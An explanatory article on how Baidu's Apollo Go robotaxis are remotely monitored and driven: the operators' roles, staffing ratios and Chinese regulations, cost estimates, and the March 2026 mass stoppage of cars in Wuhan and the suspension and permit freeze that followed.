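# Remote operators in Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service

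## What do Apollo Go's remote operators do?

Apollo Go, called Luobo Kuaipao (萝卜快跑) in Chinese, is the robotaxi service of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. Passengers order a car through an app, and often no company employee is on board. Helen Pan's slides *Reimagining Mobility*, from Baidu's American self-driving arm, date the launch to 2021, but China Internet Watch counted some 15,000 people who hailed an Apollo Go car in Beijing in the last months of 2020. By October 2026 the service had reached 30 cities, and by the end of that month its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres in automated mode, according to company figures that 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报*. Company publicity in Caijing's *百度世界2026｜全球首创！萝卜快跑携手神州租车落地无人驾驶“自驾游”服务* (2026) counts more than 240 million kilometres as "fully driverless". Baidu uses that label for trips with no company employee in the car,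 though someone in a remote centre may still be watching and can take over the driving through the mobile network.

Most public information about these remote operators comes from Baidu's launch events and sales material, and the rest comes from a few outside reports. The equipment is therefore better documented than the operators' daily work.

### Watching, advising and driving

The automated driving system is the hardware and software in the car that steer, brake and accelerate without a human. Baidu classifies its system as Level 4, which means the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a given area or certain weather. According to University of Minnesota CTS's *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles*, a Level 4 car must also stop safely once those conditions no longer hold. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should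 reach when a trip cannot or should not continue.

In *Comparing Robotaxis*, an account of rides in Wuhan and San Francisco in early 2025, Bryant Walker Smith says the standard example of a minimal risk condition is a stop on the shoulder, outside any active lane. Smith thinks the concept has become badly confused and leaves open whether Apollo Go's cars deserve the Level 4 label. Baidu Apollo's page on its sixth-generation robotaxi, *Apollo Automotive Robot*, advertises a "six-layer" strategy for reaching a minimal risk condition but does not describe the layers.

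A remote operator is anyone outside the car who monitors, assists or drives it. In remote monitoring, the operator watches the car but does not control it. In remote assistance, the operator gives the automated driving system information or advice, for instance that a lane is closed and the car may go around it, while the system keeps driving. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. The car's own system has to respond to unexpected events during remote assistance, such as a cyclist swinging out, whereas a remote driver has to see the cyclist on a screen and brake, unless some automatic protection in the car acts first.

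Baidu sometimes uses "remote assistance" to describe cases where the operator takes over the controls. Chinese rules use another term, "remote safety officer," for the person who must supervise a car with no safety officer inside and be able to intervene. In July 2024, CGTN (2024) found that some Apollo Go cars in Wuhan were supervised remotely, with a required staffing ratio of at least 1:3, while others still had a person behind the wheel.

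### From a request to a rescue

Baidu calls its remote driving service 云代驾 ("5G cloud driving") in Chinese and the "5G Remote Driving Service" in its English releases. *Daijia* (代驾) is the everyday Chinese word for a driver people hire to take them home in their own car.

Baidu first showed the service on 15 September 2020, in a live broadcast with China's state television that Huanqiu's *百度完成全球首次全无人驾驶直播,去掉安全员催生无人车共享出行新业态* (2020) describes in detail. A television presenter and a Baidu vice-president were riding through Shougang Park in Beijing with nobody in the driver's seat when they came to a temporary traffic restriction. The presenter tapped a button on the rear-seat screen, and a request appeared on the display of a control cockpit in the television studio, where an operator sat near Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li. The operator could see all the way round the car on a group of screens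 and drove it with a steering wheel, gear lever and pedals, much like those used for racing games. Once the car was clear, the operator restarted the automated driving system and the car went on by itself.

This was a staged event in a park. It shows what the controls were and what happened in what order, but gives no evidence of how often ordinary trips need such help.

Remote driving can start without a tap from the passenger. According to Baidu's press release, PR Newswire's *Baidu Apollo showcases fully automated driving capability at Baidu World 2020* (2020), either the user or the system can switch the car into "parallel driving", Baidu's term for the remotely driven state. GSMA's *Outlook on China 5G Automotive Application* (2025), a later industry report with Baidu among its contributors, defines "remote takeover" without mentioning a passenger request. In that definition, a remote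 cockpit sends the car driving instructions after the car requests help or a cloud platform detects a problem with the vehicle or driver.

It is unclear whether passengers can still summon a remote driver directly. In 2020, Electronic Design's *Autonomous Driving Demo Uses Just a 5G Remote Backup Driver* described the on-screen button as the way to do so. Five years later, the help button in the cars Smith rode in offered "SOS" or general support. Smith tried only general support and reached a customer service agent.

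A dispatching system passes cars' requests for help to operators in cockpits. Baidu presented a version of it for business customers in October 2021. According to 42how's *Apollo Moon* (2021), the car recognises that it has a problem and reports a case, software in the cloud schedules the case, and an operator in a cockpit carries out the rescue. Baidu meant it to handle temporary changes to the road, traffic control and closures. An undated Baidu Apollo product page describes four ways of pairing operators with cars.

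| How operator and car come together | What Baidu recommends it for |
|---|---|
| The operator picks one car from a screen that shows many, then starts to drive it | Blockages and faults |
| The operator binds to one car through a "synchronised driving" function and can take live control of it | Blockages and responses to risk |
| The cloud service receives many requests at once from a fleet and assigns them to cockpits by a plan, with a designated person to respond | Responses to risk, at scale |
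| The cloud service receives many requests at once from a fleet and sends them to whichever cockpits are free | Blockages and faults, at scale |

A blocked car is usually standing still, so its request can wait for a free cockpit. A car moving towards a hazard needs help immediately, which is presumably why Baidu reserves these cases for operators who have already bound themselves to a car or were designated in advance by a plan. A service can use far fewer operators if they only free stuck cars than if they must catch dangerous situations as they develop.

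It is unknown which of these modes Apollo Go uses. Baidu markets the system as a product that includes cockpits, cloud licences and communication modules for the vehicles, and 42how listed mines, ports and warehouses among its intended settings. The product page does not link any mode to the robotaxi service. It also does not detail how the operator hands control back to the car, including what the operator must check before restarting the automated system. The 2020 demonstration is therefore still the best public description of that step.

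### What 5G contributes

The quality of the live video limits how well an operator can drive. Video from several cameras takes much more data than driving commands, and the car has to upload it over mobile networks, which usually have less capacity for uploads than for downloads. Zhi-Li Zhang and Rajesh Rajamani (2025) focused on this upload in tests of remote driving that used commercial 5G networks and did not involve Baidu. Their paper, *An Experimental and Feasibility Study of Teleoperated Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the timely delivery of data from cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) critical, and examines compression and adjustable video quality as ways to cut delay. 5G helps because it offers more bandwidth and lower delay than 4G.

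Delay matters because the operator sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car obeys a moment after the operator acts. Suppose that these two lags add up to 0.2 seconds. That figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic and not a measurement of Baidu's system. At 40 km/h a car covers 40,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or about 11.1 metres per second, so the lag costs

11.1 m/s × 0.2 s ≈ 2.2 m.

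The car travels those 2.2 metres in addition to the distance it covers while the operator notices the hazard and reacts, as a driver in the seat would also have to do. At 10 km/h, a plausible speed for edging round a barrier, the car travels just over half a metre during the same lag. At 72 km/h, the highest speed that Smith noted on Wuhan's freeways, it travels 4 metres. The lag therefore matters much less when an operator is freeing a stuck car than when one is trying to avoid a collision at speed.

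Baidu has advertised a faster system than the one assumed in the example. On its Apollo product page, it promises "millisecond-level" access to remote driving, which could refer to the time taken to open a connection, the video lag or the control lag. The page gives no measured delay for any of these and no top speed for remote driving.

The connection can also drop or become unstable. Baidu lists backup for both "network" and "5G" among the safety features on its page about the sixth-generation car. On the product page, it promises to check the cockpit, network and vehicle continuously and to respond according to the severity of the fault. When 42how asked about poor transmission in 2021, a Baidu engineer said the car's own automated driving system would take emergency action, such as stopping. The engineer was describing intended behaviour. There is stronger evidence of how the cars behave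 in a real failure, mainly from the stoppage of Apollo Go cars on Wuhan's elevated roads that DoNews' *萝卜快跑* reported on 1 April 2026.

### The staff

At the 2020 launch, Baidu stated that every remote operator had completed more than 1,000 hours of cloud driving training without an accident, and could therefore ensure the safety of passengers and pedestrians. That is about 25 working weeks of 40 hours, which is substantial practice if the figure is right. In its release on PR Newswire, Baidu did not give the number of operators, define an accident or specify whether the training took place on public roads. A clean training record also cannot show how operators perform when a request arrives without warning from a car with people in it. Baidu predicted in the same release that one operator would look after several vehicles, since extreme situations would be rare.

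Sixth Tone's *On the Go*, a translated feature about staff in Wuhan, describes the workforce in more detail. Baidu recruits its safety operators from among driving instructors and examiners, ride-hailing drivers, military veterans and vehicle quality inspectors, and wants either long driving experience or knowledge of vehicle and road safety. Wang Juan, 43, had tested vehicles for a Sino-French carmaker for 20 years before taking voluntary redundancy. Li Cheng, 34, was a driving test examiner and then a ride-hailing driver before joining in June 2022. As a ride-hailing driver, Li worked eight to twelve hours a day and kept 200 to 300 yuan after fuel. The new job paid roughly the same, with insurance and a fixed finishing time.

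"Safety operator" covers several jobs. Some operators sit behind the wheel during tests and intervene only in an emergency. Others check roadworks, traffic lights and detours in districts the service is about to enter; Li moved into that role when Baidu expanded its coverage in 2023. A separate group works remotely and, according to Sixth Tone, monitors all the cars in service in real time. The article also mentions remote commands to avoid obstacles or accidents. If that wording is exact, the remote staff do more than free cars that have already stopped. But both people profiled in the article describe work inside test cars or on the road, so it has no first-hand account of a shift in a remote centre that would show how many screens an operator watches, how often requests come in or how long a takeover lasts.

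An operator in a test car may take control when another vehicle forces its way into the lane, or to avoid the spray from a street-sprinkling truck. The operator records the situation, and Wang says Baidu's programmers use data from every takeover to make the system handle such situations more like an experienced driver. The immediate purpose of a takeover is safety, but it also shows where the software fell short of a human driver. Baidu probably uses data from remote takeovers in the same way, though Wang's examples all come from inside the car.

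### Baidu's wheel and Waymo's advice

Smith compares Apollo Go's remote driving with a different design that Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, says it uses. When Apollo Go's system needs help, a remote driver in Baidu's Wuhan support centre steers, brakes and accelerates the car with vehicle-like controls. Waymo's system instead requests input from a remote assistant, who may advise it but, according to Waymo, does not direct its steering, braking or acceleration in real time.

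An operator with a wheel and pedals can get a car out of a situation that its software does not understand at all, where advice might be useless because the system cannot turn it into a safe path. But the quality of the driving then depends on the video, the network and the operator's attention throughout the takeover. Under Waymo's arrangement, a slow reply mostly means a longer wait, provided that the car has found a safe place or way to wait.

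Passengers can hardly tell when a remote operator takes over. Smith did not know whether one had ever taken control during the Wuhan rides, but suspected it at several points when the car drove more assertively while the steering wheel turned more gradually. Once the car got stuck on a congested freeway between two streams of merging traffic until somebody got it out, and Smith guessed it was a remote driver. These are one passenger's impressions from a few trips, and there are no public Baidu logs to check them against. They are consistent with Baidu's own accounts of its system, since the operator drives the car in the 2020 broadcast, in the business version of 2021 and on the product page.

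This affects staffing because an assistant who has sent advice can turn to the next car, while an operator can drive only one car at a time. While the operator is driving one car remotely, the others assigned to that operator have to continue without help or wait.

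## How many cars does each remote operator cover?

The clearest figure Baidu has given for its remote staffing dates from 2022, when each operator covered two to three cars. National guidelines have since set a maximum of three. It is unclear how many cars each Apollo Go operator covers today.

Chinese rules usually express this limit as a ratio of operators to cars of "no less than 1:3", meaning there must be at least one operator for every three cars.

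### Baidu's own figures

Baidu started with one operator per car. In December 2020, Beijing licensed the company to test five cars in designated areas without a safety driver on board. The city had revised its rules a month earlier to give companies more scope to replace that driver with a remote operator. According to a Baidu statement cited in Che's *Baidu’s Apollo gets green light to test AD cars in Beijing*, five safety drivers would be able to control the five cars over 5G if necessary. It is unclear whether Beijing required this ratio or Baidu chose it. Baidu had already forecast at the September launch that each operator would cover several cars.

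Baidu had moved some way towards that by August 2022, when it received permits for paid rides with no employee on board in Wuhan and Chongqing. Brad Templeton (2022) gives the company's figure as roughly two to three vehicles per remote monitor in *Baidu starts paid robotaxi service in China*. The service was small then, running from about nine to five in 13 square kilometres of Wuhan and 30 square kilometres of Chongqing's Yongchuan district.

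This is Baidu's description of its own staffing, and no outsider appears to have checked it. It is also unclear whether a "monitor" was the person who would drive the car remotely or a colleague who only watched.

Later press reports mostly give the legal minimum for staffing, not actual staffing. CGTN's 1:3 for Wuhan in July 2024 was a requirement, and Baidu may have employed more operators than that. In *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (October 2026), the motoring outlet AutocarMax called the 1:3 rule the main bottleneck for driverless taxis. If that is right, companies probably staff at or close to the minimum, but AutocarMax gives no headcount for Apollo Go.

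### The legal minimum

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, dated 21 November 2023, set a national minimum of one remote safety officer for every three "fully autonomous" taxis. These taxis may use remote officers if safety is assured, the city government approves and the cars stay within designated areas. Buses must have a driver or safety officer on board, and so, in principle, must trucks.

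The clause is an awkward fit for Apollo Go, because Baidu calls its system Level 4. The ministry also requires a safety officer on board "conditionally" and "highly" automated taxis. It takes these categories from a national standard, which defines "highly automated" as Level 4 and "fully automated" as Level 5. Read literally, the guidelines would therefore require a safety officer in every Apollo Go car.

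This may be because the guidelines cover only vehicles that the industry authorities have approved as products, while robotaxis may still be running under separate rules for testing and demonstration. But Wuhan's 1:3 requirement suggests that the ratio is also applied outside the guidelines' formal scope.

Local transport authorities may set stricter requirements than the ministry's, and Shanghai has done so. Its measures for testing and demonstration took effect on 30 October 2026 and run for five years. Article 20 requires one remote safety officer per car by default, but a company may get approval for each officer to cover up to three cars. This summary comes from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide whose compiler used language models and warns readers to consult the official texts. According to the same guide, Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, has required at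 least one safety officer for every three vehicles since September 2026.

| Date | Operators to cars | Who gave the figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | One to "several" | Baidu, at the launch of 5G cloud driving | A forecast |
| December 2020 | 5:5, or 1:1 | Baidu, cited by Che | Planned staffing for licensed tests in Beijing |
| August 2022 | About 1:2 to 1:3 | Baidu, cited by Templeton | Staffing at the start of paid driverless rides |
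| November 2023 | No less than 1:3 | Chinese Ministry of Transport | National minimum in trial guidelines |
| July 2024 | At least 1:3 | CGTN | Requirement for remotely supervised cars in Wuhan |
| September 2026 | At least 1:3 | Jiangmen, in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* | Local minimum |
| October 2026 | 1:1, or down to 1:3 with approval | Shanghai, in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* | Local minimum for testing and demonstration |

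These figures do not contradict each other, but only the one from August 2022 describes how Baidu staffed a working service.

It is unclear whether Beijing, Wuhan, Shenzhen or Hong Kong sets a different ratio in its own rules. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, requires companies running cars with an empty driver's seat to have a remote system that can monitor the cars and intervene. The guide gives no ratio for the district.

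### What the operators must be able to do

A limit of three cars makes more sense given what regulators expect the operator to do. China's Ministry of Transport requires safety officers to know the routes and traffic rules and be able to take control in an emergency. Companies must also retrain them promptly whenever the automated driving functions change.

Two draft group standards, which are voluntary documents issued by industry associations, give more detail. Baidu's subsidiary Beijing Baidu Zhixing, a police research centre and the Wuhan traffic police helped to write one of them, the China Road Traffic Safety Association's *智能网联汽车运行安全保障人员能力要求与培训考核规范* (2024). Under this draft, a remote safety officer must hold a suitable driving licence, have at least three years of driving experience, and pass a theory test and a practical test.

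The theory test normally lasts 40 minutes, and the pass mark is 90 out of 100. Emergency handling makes up 40% of the questions. Practical training takes place mainly at the remote driving console, where candidates drive a car first on a closed site and then on real roads. They must also show that they can free a stuck car and take over both with and without a warning from the system.

The draft lists the situations in which an officer must be able to take over. Some begin with a request from the car, but in others the officer has to notice the problem, such as when a collision looks likely or the car is breaking a traffic rule. An operator with these duties has to watch the traffic around every assigned car rather than wait for requests, which is already a lot to do with three cars.

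The other draft covers an operator's shift. According to the China Academy of Transportation Sciences' drafting notes for *自动驾驶出租汽车示范应用远程安全员操作规范* (2025), operators take an alcohol test before work, then check the console, the network and the cars. While the cars are running normally, operators watch them and their surroundings, and anyone who feels unwell must report it and be replaced. When operators hand cars over to each other, they check the state of each car again. At the end of the shift, they may leave only once the management platform has confirmed it.

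The academy surveyed Baidu and three other robotaxi companies for this work. It concluded in January 2025 that operating rules for remote safety officers were still undefined and that the companies' internal rules were incomplete. It is unclear whether either draft has since become a final standard, or how closely Baidu follows the drafts.

The China Road Traffic Safety Association also distinguishes remote safety officers from the people who monitor the fleet on a safety platform and can tell an officer to take over, and from the ground staff who travel to a car after a breakdown or crash. A ratio of 1:3 counts only the officers at the consoles, so the number of people employed per car is higher.

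### Why the ratio matters for cost

A robotaxi company saves money by removing the driver, but each operator it has to employ reduces that saving. AutocarMax says safety officers account for 38% of Apollo Go's average cost per ride, which would make them its largest expense, but gives no source for the figure. The outlet also reproduces estimates by the Chinese broker Shenwan Hongyuan of what one car costs and earns in a day.

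| Yuan per car per day | Fifth-generation car | Sixth-generation car |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90 | 90 |
| Labour | 230 | 77 |
| Depreciation (and maintenance, for the fifth generation) | 255 | 127 |
| Total cost | 575 | 294 |
| Revenue | 240 | 288 |
| Result | −335 | −6 |

Labour's share of the total cost falls from 40% to 26%, and the 153 yuan saved on labour is more than the 128 yuan saved on the vehicle. The broker's labour figure for the newer car is almost exactly a third of its figure for the older one. Moving from one car per operator to three would produce that drop, though AutocarMax does not explain the assumption behind it.

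The hours of service make the estimate harder to interpret. Smith found that Apollo Go was running around the clock in large parts of Wuhan in early 2025. If every car runs all day and one operator working an eight-hour shift covers three cars, those three cars need three shifts a day, or one shift per car. A shift probably costs about 230 yuan, judging by the pay reported in Sixth Tone's feature. The broker's 230 yuan could therefore mean one operator per car for a single shift, or one operator per three cars for a full day. The estimate shows that labour costs matter a great deal, but it can't be used to determine Apollo Go's ratio.

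It does give a sense of what a looser rule would be worth. Suppose that the 77 yuan assumes 1:3 and that regulators allowed 1:20, with everything else unchanged. Labour would cost

77 × 3 ÷ 20 ≈ 12 yuan per car per day,

and the sixth-generation car's loss of 6 yuan would become a profit of about 59. Baidu cannot make this change by itself. As AutocarMax points out, the ratio depends on what regulators will tolerate, and that depends on how the cars perform on the road.

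### Why the ratio is not an intervention rate

The 1:3 ratio is based on how many people are on duty. Regulators can require many people to be on duty even if they have little to do, so the ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the cars need a great deal of help.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars makes the difference clear. Apollo Go has already passed that size worldwide, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Baidu's Apollo Go surpasses 11 million rides, expands global fleet*. Assume that each car needs three minutes of help every two hours and that an operator can help only one car at a time. These numbers are invented for the example. The average number of operators busy at any moment is then

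1,000 × 3 ÷ 120 = 25.

A 1:3 rule requires 334 operators on duty, of whom about 7% would be helping a car at any moment while the rest watched. The cars need the same amount of help under a 1:20 rule, but the company would need only 50 operators, and half of them would be busy.

The ratio limits how much help each car can get. In two hours, an operator with three cars can give each one at most 40 minutes on average, and an operator with 20 cars can give each one six. So if a company runs a reliable service at 1:20, its cars must seldom need a remote driver. A ratio of 1:3 shows very little, because the cars could need help anywhere from almost never to a third of the time.

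The spare operators matter when many cars need help together. If requests arrive independently, the number of cars needing help at once will usually stay within about ten of the average of 25, so 50 operators would almost always be enough. But cars that share software and a mobile network can fail at the same moment, as the stoppage on Wuhan's elevated roads suggests. Suppose that 100 further cars ask for help at once:

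- With 334 operators, 309 are free. All 100 cars get help immediately and are moving again after three minutes.
- With 50 operators, 25 are free. They need four rounds of three minutes, or 12 minutes, and the last 25 cars wait nine minutes before anyone starts to help them.

This assumes that the other 25 operators keep up with routine requests and that the remote system still works. It also assumes, optimistically, that each car takes no longer to free in a mass failure than at any other time. Even so, it shows that if regulators loosened the ratio, ordinary service might look the same, but recovery from a large failure would take much longer.

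No one seems to have published a figure for how often Apollo Go's remote operators intervene. Sixth Tone reports no count of takeovers, and Smith's suspicions about a few rides aren't enough to calculate a rate.

AutocarMax cites Baidu test data in which an automated system handled 75% to 85% of difficult scenes, such as heavy rain, glare and oddly shaped obstacles, compared with about 98% for human drivers. The figures are for a Level 3 system and do not include how often such scenes come up on an ordinary trip, so they are not an intervention rate either.

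Baidu almost certainly has the data. The Chinese Ministry of Transport expects operating companies to record whether a car is under automated or other control, along with any remote commands it receives. Cars must also send key operating data live to the company and the local authorities, so officials may hold some of this information too. Useful public figures would give the number of takeovers per 1,000 kilometres and how long they lasted, and would count takeovers the car requested separately from those the operator initiated. Only operator-initiated takeovers show how often the system missed a problem that a person noticed.

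## What happens when cars get stuck or remote help fails?

When an Apollo Go car cannot continue, it stops and waits until its own system finds a way forward, a remote operator drives it out, or staff reach it by road. This approach suits cars that get stuck one at a time, but on the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars stopped in Wuhan's traffic at about the same time. Some passengers waited around two hours for help, and the service in the city shut down for four months.

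### Everyday stoppages

A blocked lane is the most common example of why a robotaxi might need remote driving, and Baidu used it in its 2020 demonstration. Smith's rides in Wuhan in early 2025 included less obvious cases. Apollo Go picks passengers up only at fixed points, and each car seems to aim for one precise spot on the road. If another vehicle is standing there, the robotaxi waits instead of pulling in behind it or looking for another space. At one popular location, several robotaxis queued. Some pickup points are in active traffic lanes, so a waiting car can hold up the traffic behind it.

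The software may treat such a delay as normal and never send a request for help. A car that waits long enough is stuck, but Baidu has not published how long a car waits before it sends a request.

Merging is harder because waiting may not help. Smith suspected that a remote driver had to free the car when it got caught between two merging streams of traffic on the freeway. The cars often left enough room for others to cut in front, then had to slow down. In dense traffic, a car that drives like this can wait a long time for a gap, whereas a human driver would edge forward and expect somebody to give way.

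On another trip, the car stopped abruptly near an exit ramp. A recorded voice said the emergency brake had engaged and told Smith not to get out. Smith does not say why the car stopped, and a passenger can rarely tell a real hazard from a false alarm or a fault.

Other road users had already complained about similar behaviour. By July 2024, a public message board in Wuhan held 324 messages about Apollo Go, according to the technology outlet 钛媒体. Several described cars that stood still at green lights, stopped in the middle of a turn or drove into a junction on red. In one reply, the administration of Wuhan's Economic Development Zone said the car was a test vehicle still being adjusted. That same month, a passenger told Qianjiang Evening News (2024) that the car hesitated at complicated junctions and waited for oncoming traffic that was still far away, while drivers queued behind it and honked.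 These complaints don't show how often such problems occur, because people rarely report uneventful trips.

### From remote help to staff on the scene

Baidu has not published a full procedure for a stuck car. Its business presentations, the draft industry standards and passengers' accounts suggest that remote help comes first. If an operator cannot drive the car clear, ground staff travel to it and drive it away or arrange its recovery.

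Some cars need ground staff straight away because a remote driver can't free them. In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

It is unclear whether the customer service agents behind the help button can see the car's cameras or send it commands. A Waymo agent directed Smith's robotaxi to pull over, but Smith did not ask Apollo Go's agent to do the same.

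### The evening of 31 March

A passenger surnamed Zhou got into a robotaxi in Wuhan at about 8:30 p.m., according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The car kept announcing that there was a problem and advised her not to open the door. After a little more than ten minutes, it stopped on an elevated road, which would have been at around 8:40 or 8:45. Police received their first reports of blocked roads at 8:57, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Traffic police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff then went out to the cars.

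A traffic police officer gave the figure of at least 100 cars in a video that the Shanghai news outlet The Paper published and Reuters reported. A later commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), put the number at about 80 to 100. Social media users spoke of hundreds. Baidu has given no number, so the share of its Wuhan fleet that kept running is also unclear.

Many of the cars stopped in live traffic. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, and videos of others at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but that was of little use on an elevated road with traffic passing on both sides.

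One passenger, a man surnamed Lu, was stuck on the Third Ring Road with large trucks going by. He filmed the system repeatedly cutting off his calls from the rear-seat screen. He was eventually promised a specialist through a telephone hotline, but nobody had come after almost an hour, so he called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 p.m. and escorted him off the road. Another passenger, Zhou, waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came, until passing traffic police rescued her. ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) mentions a passenger who called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

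A second account, apparently from the same Lu, differs about the in-car SOS system. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the car left the main carriageway only after the system responded, whereas City News Service quotes him calling it useless. If the car did move after an SOS response, Baidu could probably still reach at least one stopped car, or had regained contact with it, that evening.

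At least one passenger got through more easily. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) repeats the passenger's account to Red Star News. The car moved jerkily from the start, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message that the driving system was abnormal and staff should arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

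Compensation also varied. Lu was offered a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each, while Zhou said she had paid the full fare and heard nothing about compensation.

Other drivers also ran into stopped robotaxis. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* reports that a Tank 300, a Chinese off-road vehicle, hit one on the Dongfeng Avenue elevated road and suffered severe front-end damage. The authorities held both sides liable. Wang mentions videos of similar rear-end collisions. Police said nobody was injured, but a car stopped in a fast lane at night could easily have caused a more serious crash.

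### The disputed cause

In the early hours of 1 April, Wuhan's traffic police issued a preliminary finding that a "system failure" had caused the stoppage. That term could cover a fault in the cars, in Baidu's cloud computers or in the connection between them. Other people offered more specific explanations.

| Source of the explanation | Explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan traffic police | A system failure | Preliminary finding, with the investigation still open |
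| Apollo Go customer service and a recorded message in Lu's car | A network problem | What passengers heard during the outage |
| Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, quoted by Wang | Lost communication between the cars and the backend, more likely than a fault in the driving software | Inference from the simultaneous stops |
| Unnamed industry insiders, cited by Consumer Daily and ChinaEVHome | An automatic safety check that made the cars stop | Inference from how such systems work |
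| Press accounts by 数智研究社 and ifeng | A lost cloud connection, or a fault in the cloud system | Neither names a source for this |

ChinaEVHome's opening summary attributes the safety-stop theory to the authorities, but the body of the article attributes it to industry observers. The police do not appear to have endorsed the theory in their notice.

These explanations are compatible. A fault in Baidu's cloud could have cut the connection, the cars could have responded with a safety stop, and the police could have described all of this as a system failure. A safety stop would be consistent with the emergency action that a Baidu engineer described in 2021.

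A general failure of the mobile network seems unlikely, because passengers could still make calls on their own phones and at least one car's SOS line worked. But the data link for remote driving may run through different equipment and could have failed while the voice line stayed up. A bad software update or corrupted map data could also stop many cars at once. Baidu had already suspended operations in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to Consumer Daily.

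The safety-stop theory explains why the cars halted, but not why so many halted in traffic lanes or why it took so long to move them. Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over.

On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating the root cause and would publish their findings. In July, a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, said neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details. Consumer Daily reported the same in September, and neither party seems to have published a cause since.

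On 18 August, Baidu updated the risk notice in its ordering app to list network faults, communication failures, hacking and power faults as known risks, which users accept when they order a car.

### Why a shared failure defeats remote help

A shared fault can do more than send operators many requests at once. It can also disable the tool they would use to respond.

The earlier example, in which 334 operators could absorb 100 extra requests, applies only if the remote system is working. If the video or control link is down, those operators cannot drive any cars, and hiring more would not help. The outcome then depends on what the cars can do alone and how quickly people can reach them.

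Suppose that a company has 25 ground crews and that each needs 30 minutes to reach a car and move it. The numbers are invented, but they give a sense of the scale. Clearing 100 cars takes

100 ÷ 25 × 30 minutes = 120 minutes,

and the last passengers wait an hour and a half before a crew even sets out for them. The real delay could be longer, because the stopped cars block the roads that the crews have to use. Customer service also receives a rush of calls, which may be why some passengers in Wuhan could not get through.

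It is unclear which part of the remote system failed in Wuhan. The operators may have lost contact with the cars, or kept contact but had too many cars to handle. They may also have been able to see the cars but not restart them safely. The remedy depends on the cause. More operators would help only if there were too few, while a lost link calls for a backup connection without the same weak point, or for cars that can leave the traffic lane by themselves.

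Waymo had a comparable failure in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals across San Francisco. Its robotaxis blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that public safety staff were having to move the cars and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo's operators advise the cars instead of driving them, so mass stoppages are not unique to Baidu's form of remote control. In San Francisco, though, the cause was external and publicly known, and Waymo has since changed its software.

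### The suspension and the permit freeze

Apollo Go's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. Two early reports conflict with this. ChinaEVHome wrote that the affected cars were running normally again that morning, and customer service told Wang that operations in the city had resumed. Some cars may have driven again for a few hours before the suspension. The agents may also have been badly informed, since one told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction.

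Evidence from the following months indicates a long suspension. In late June, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) described rows of robotaxis standing under covers in a Wuhan car park. The app still listed Wuhan as an open city and let people request a ride, but then showed that no cars were available.

The disruption spread well beyond Wuhan. Regulators ordered robotaxi companies to inspect their operations and correct problems, and several slowed their expansion, according to Caixin reporting cited in 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). China also stopped issuing new permits in April. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Gioino. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* also describes a nationwide halt and a fall in the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies.

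The freeze applied to new permits and did not by itself take existing cars off the road, but Apollo Go had also stopped running in several other cities. By late June, 王 found normal service in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, while Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou and Jiaxing still had none. The returning cars carried new safety cards showing passengers where to find the emergency pull ring and escape hammer.

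Regulators finished their review of the industry in late June, and some cities gradually began to issue permits again, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's report in The Star. One of the first new permits went to Momenta, another Chinese self-driving company, for trials in Shenzhen. The public does not know what the review found about Apollo Go's remote system.

### The return to Wuhan

In early July, Wuhan residents began posting pictures of Apollo Go cars back on the streets, some with safety drivers inside. Most of the fleet was still parked on 9 July, according to 数智研究社. By 3 August, people could order rides in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang, ifeng reported.

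Apollo Go users in Wuhan's Economic Development Zone completed trips, but in Caidian the app accepted orders and people then waited a long time without a car. Industry insiders told Consumer Daily that the company was avoiding the busy centre and concentrating on simpler suburban roads. Before the outage, Apollo Go's operating area in Wuhan had covered 3,000 square kilometres.

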